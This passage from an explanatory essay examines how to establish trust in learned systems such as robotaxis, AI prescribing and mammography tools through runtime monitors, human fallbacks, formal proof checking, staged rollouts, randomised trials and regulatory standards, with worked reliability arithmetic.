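Another approach accepts that the model will fail and tries to catch it. A monitor watches the model and hands control to something simpler when it detects trouble, such as a doctor or a program that stops the car. If the model makes a dangerous error with probability p, and the monitor misses a share m of those errors, the remaining rate is

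p × m.

With an error rate of p = 1% and a monitor miss rate of m = 10%, the rate of undetected errors is 0.1%. The relevant m is the miss rate on the model's own errors, which can be much worse than the miss rate on unusual inputs. The detectors tested on Waterbirds missed about three-quarters of the landscapes that shared a cue with the training data. A monitor with that miss rate would reduce undetected errors only from 1% to 0.75%. A sensor that works differently, such as radar beside a camera, is less likely to fail at the same time as the camera, and the National Academies suggest adding such sensors.

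The fallback also has to work, including when many systems need it at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company then paused its service and directed the cars to pull over.

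Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once an hour, and 20 people each handle one request a minute. Together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough. If a blackout triples the requests, the queue grows by 1,800 an hour. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this backlog.

Stopping is usually safe for a single car, but hundreds of stopped cars are a hazard. The same power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could act more decisively. That reduces staff workload, but it also means relying more on the model in the conditions where people used to check it.

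### Checking each answer

When a program can check an answer completely, users can rely on the answer without knowing how reliable the model is. For example, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof's correctness therefore doesn't depend on the distribution of the model's training data.

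The same idea works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

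A checked proof establishes only the property that was proved, so someone still has to decide whether that property is the one that matters. For example, the proofs for one library used on RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't rule out memory errors on larger inputs, or incorrect results from a program that runs safely.

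Checking also replaces wrong answers with no answer. If a model's success rate drops from 90% to 20% on unfamiliar problems, a perfect checker ensures that every accepted answer is still correct, but the user gets no answer to 80% of those problems. This is acceptable when a mathematician is using the model, but may not be when the model is driving a car in traffic.

Most uses allow only partial checks. A pharmacy program can reject a dose above the legal maximum, but it can't check whether the patient has the disease being treated.

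### Releasing in stages

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that companies commonly start a new type of autonomous vehicle on a small scale and expand if no surprises occur. Waymo opened its service in Houston and Dallas to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. It planned to carry its own employees first in four more cities, including Denver and Tampa.

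The rule of three shows what each stage buys. After n clean trips, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many trips, up to 30 failures could be expected in it:

10n × 3/n = 30.

This is true whatever n is. If the next stage is only twice as large, the figure is six. Expanding use slowly therefore limits how many people a hidden fault can harm before someone finds it, but one clean stage does not show that the next will be clean.

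The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the last and that the operator notices failures quickly. Riders from a waiting list may use a service differently from later customers, and a fault that appears only during a city-wide power cut won't show up in a stage without one.

### Two medical cases

Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit. The state's pilot combines several of these safeguards, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

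If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 sound prescriptions, that limit falls to 0.6%. These limits are useful for common errors, such as choosing too strong a cream, but weak for rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous condition that the AI mistook for acne, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients had it.

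The weekly sample is even weaker. If the error rate has risen to 1% and the physicians check 20 prescriptions, they have only an 18% chance of seeing an error that week. The short list of treatments does more to limit harm from a wrong prescription because it works even when nobody notices the mistake, but it doesn't help a patient whose real illness goes untreated.

A randomised trial tests whether patients do better with the system than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

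The trial randomly assigned women to one of the two types of reading, so both groups came from the same distribution and the difference in their results is good evidence of the AI's effect. The trial also tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the AI, which no test of the model alone can do.

Detecting more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, because these are the ones screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial supports using this procedure in Swedish screening, but it is weaker evidence for using it in another country with different scanners, or for using a later version of the software.

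### What official rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and requires their instructions for use to include their accuracy. It gives no figure for what level is appropriate. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

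European aviation guidance is more technical. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that their data covers them, and provide quantifiable limits on generalisation error. Such limits normally assume that data in use and in testing come from the same distribution, so their validity depends heavily on how well the applicant has described the operating conditions.

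ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough. For example, a system whose camera works perfectly may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in a costume. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark.

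Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance how it will modify an AI medical device and how it will test each modification. If the agency approves the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is stricter, requiring a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how the system operates.

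These documents mostly require the developer to name the conditions, justify the evidence and monitor the system after release. None sets a single maximum failure rate for all learned systems. This is sensible because the right evidence varies so much, but it leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. The National Academies found that guidance had progressed by the end of 2024 but that new standards and testing methods were still needed, both across industries and within each one.

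### General certificates or case-by-case approval

A foundation model may have thousands of uses, and testing each one separately is expensive. If a training method makes models generalise better, certifying the method or the model once would be convenient.

Some guarantees hold across many distributions. A limit on the worst group's error also applies to every mixture of the named groups. A formal proof holds for every distribution within its region, and a complete checker works for any distribution. But each of these guarantees requires someone to specify beforehand what counts as correct or which groups exist.

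No such definition is available for a diagnosis, and by the earlier argument about two worlds, no certificate based on the training data alone can cover a group of patients absent from that data. The National Academies add that overall performance measures are usually not enough to evaluate safety, which is a practical objection to general approval. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers who ran the benchmark audit warn that choosing a model by tests that don't reflect its intended use can reinforce its reliance on spurious correlations.

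A middle course is to approve a procedure and then apply it to each case. The American plans for changing medical devices work this way. Waymo also runs every software release through the same safety process, and argues that its crash record builds confidence that the process will give similar results in new areas.

That argument is reasonable, but the number of miles makes it look stronger than it is. Its strength depends on how often the process has worked in a new place, and Waymo's crash comparison covers five metropolitan areas. If we treat each area as an independent trial and count all five as successes, the chance of failure in the next could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 areas without a failure. Knowing how a new city resembles the earlier ones can justify more confidence, and the first months of driving there can test that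 confidence.
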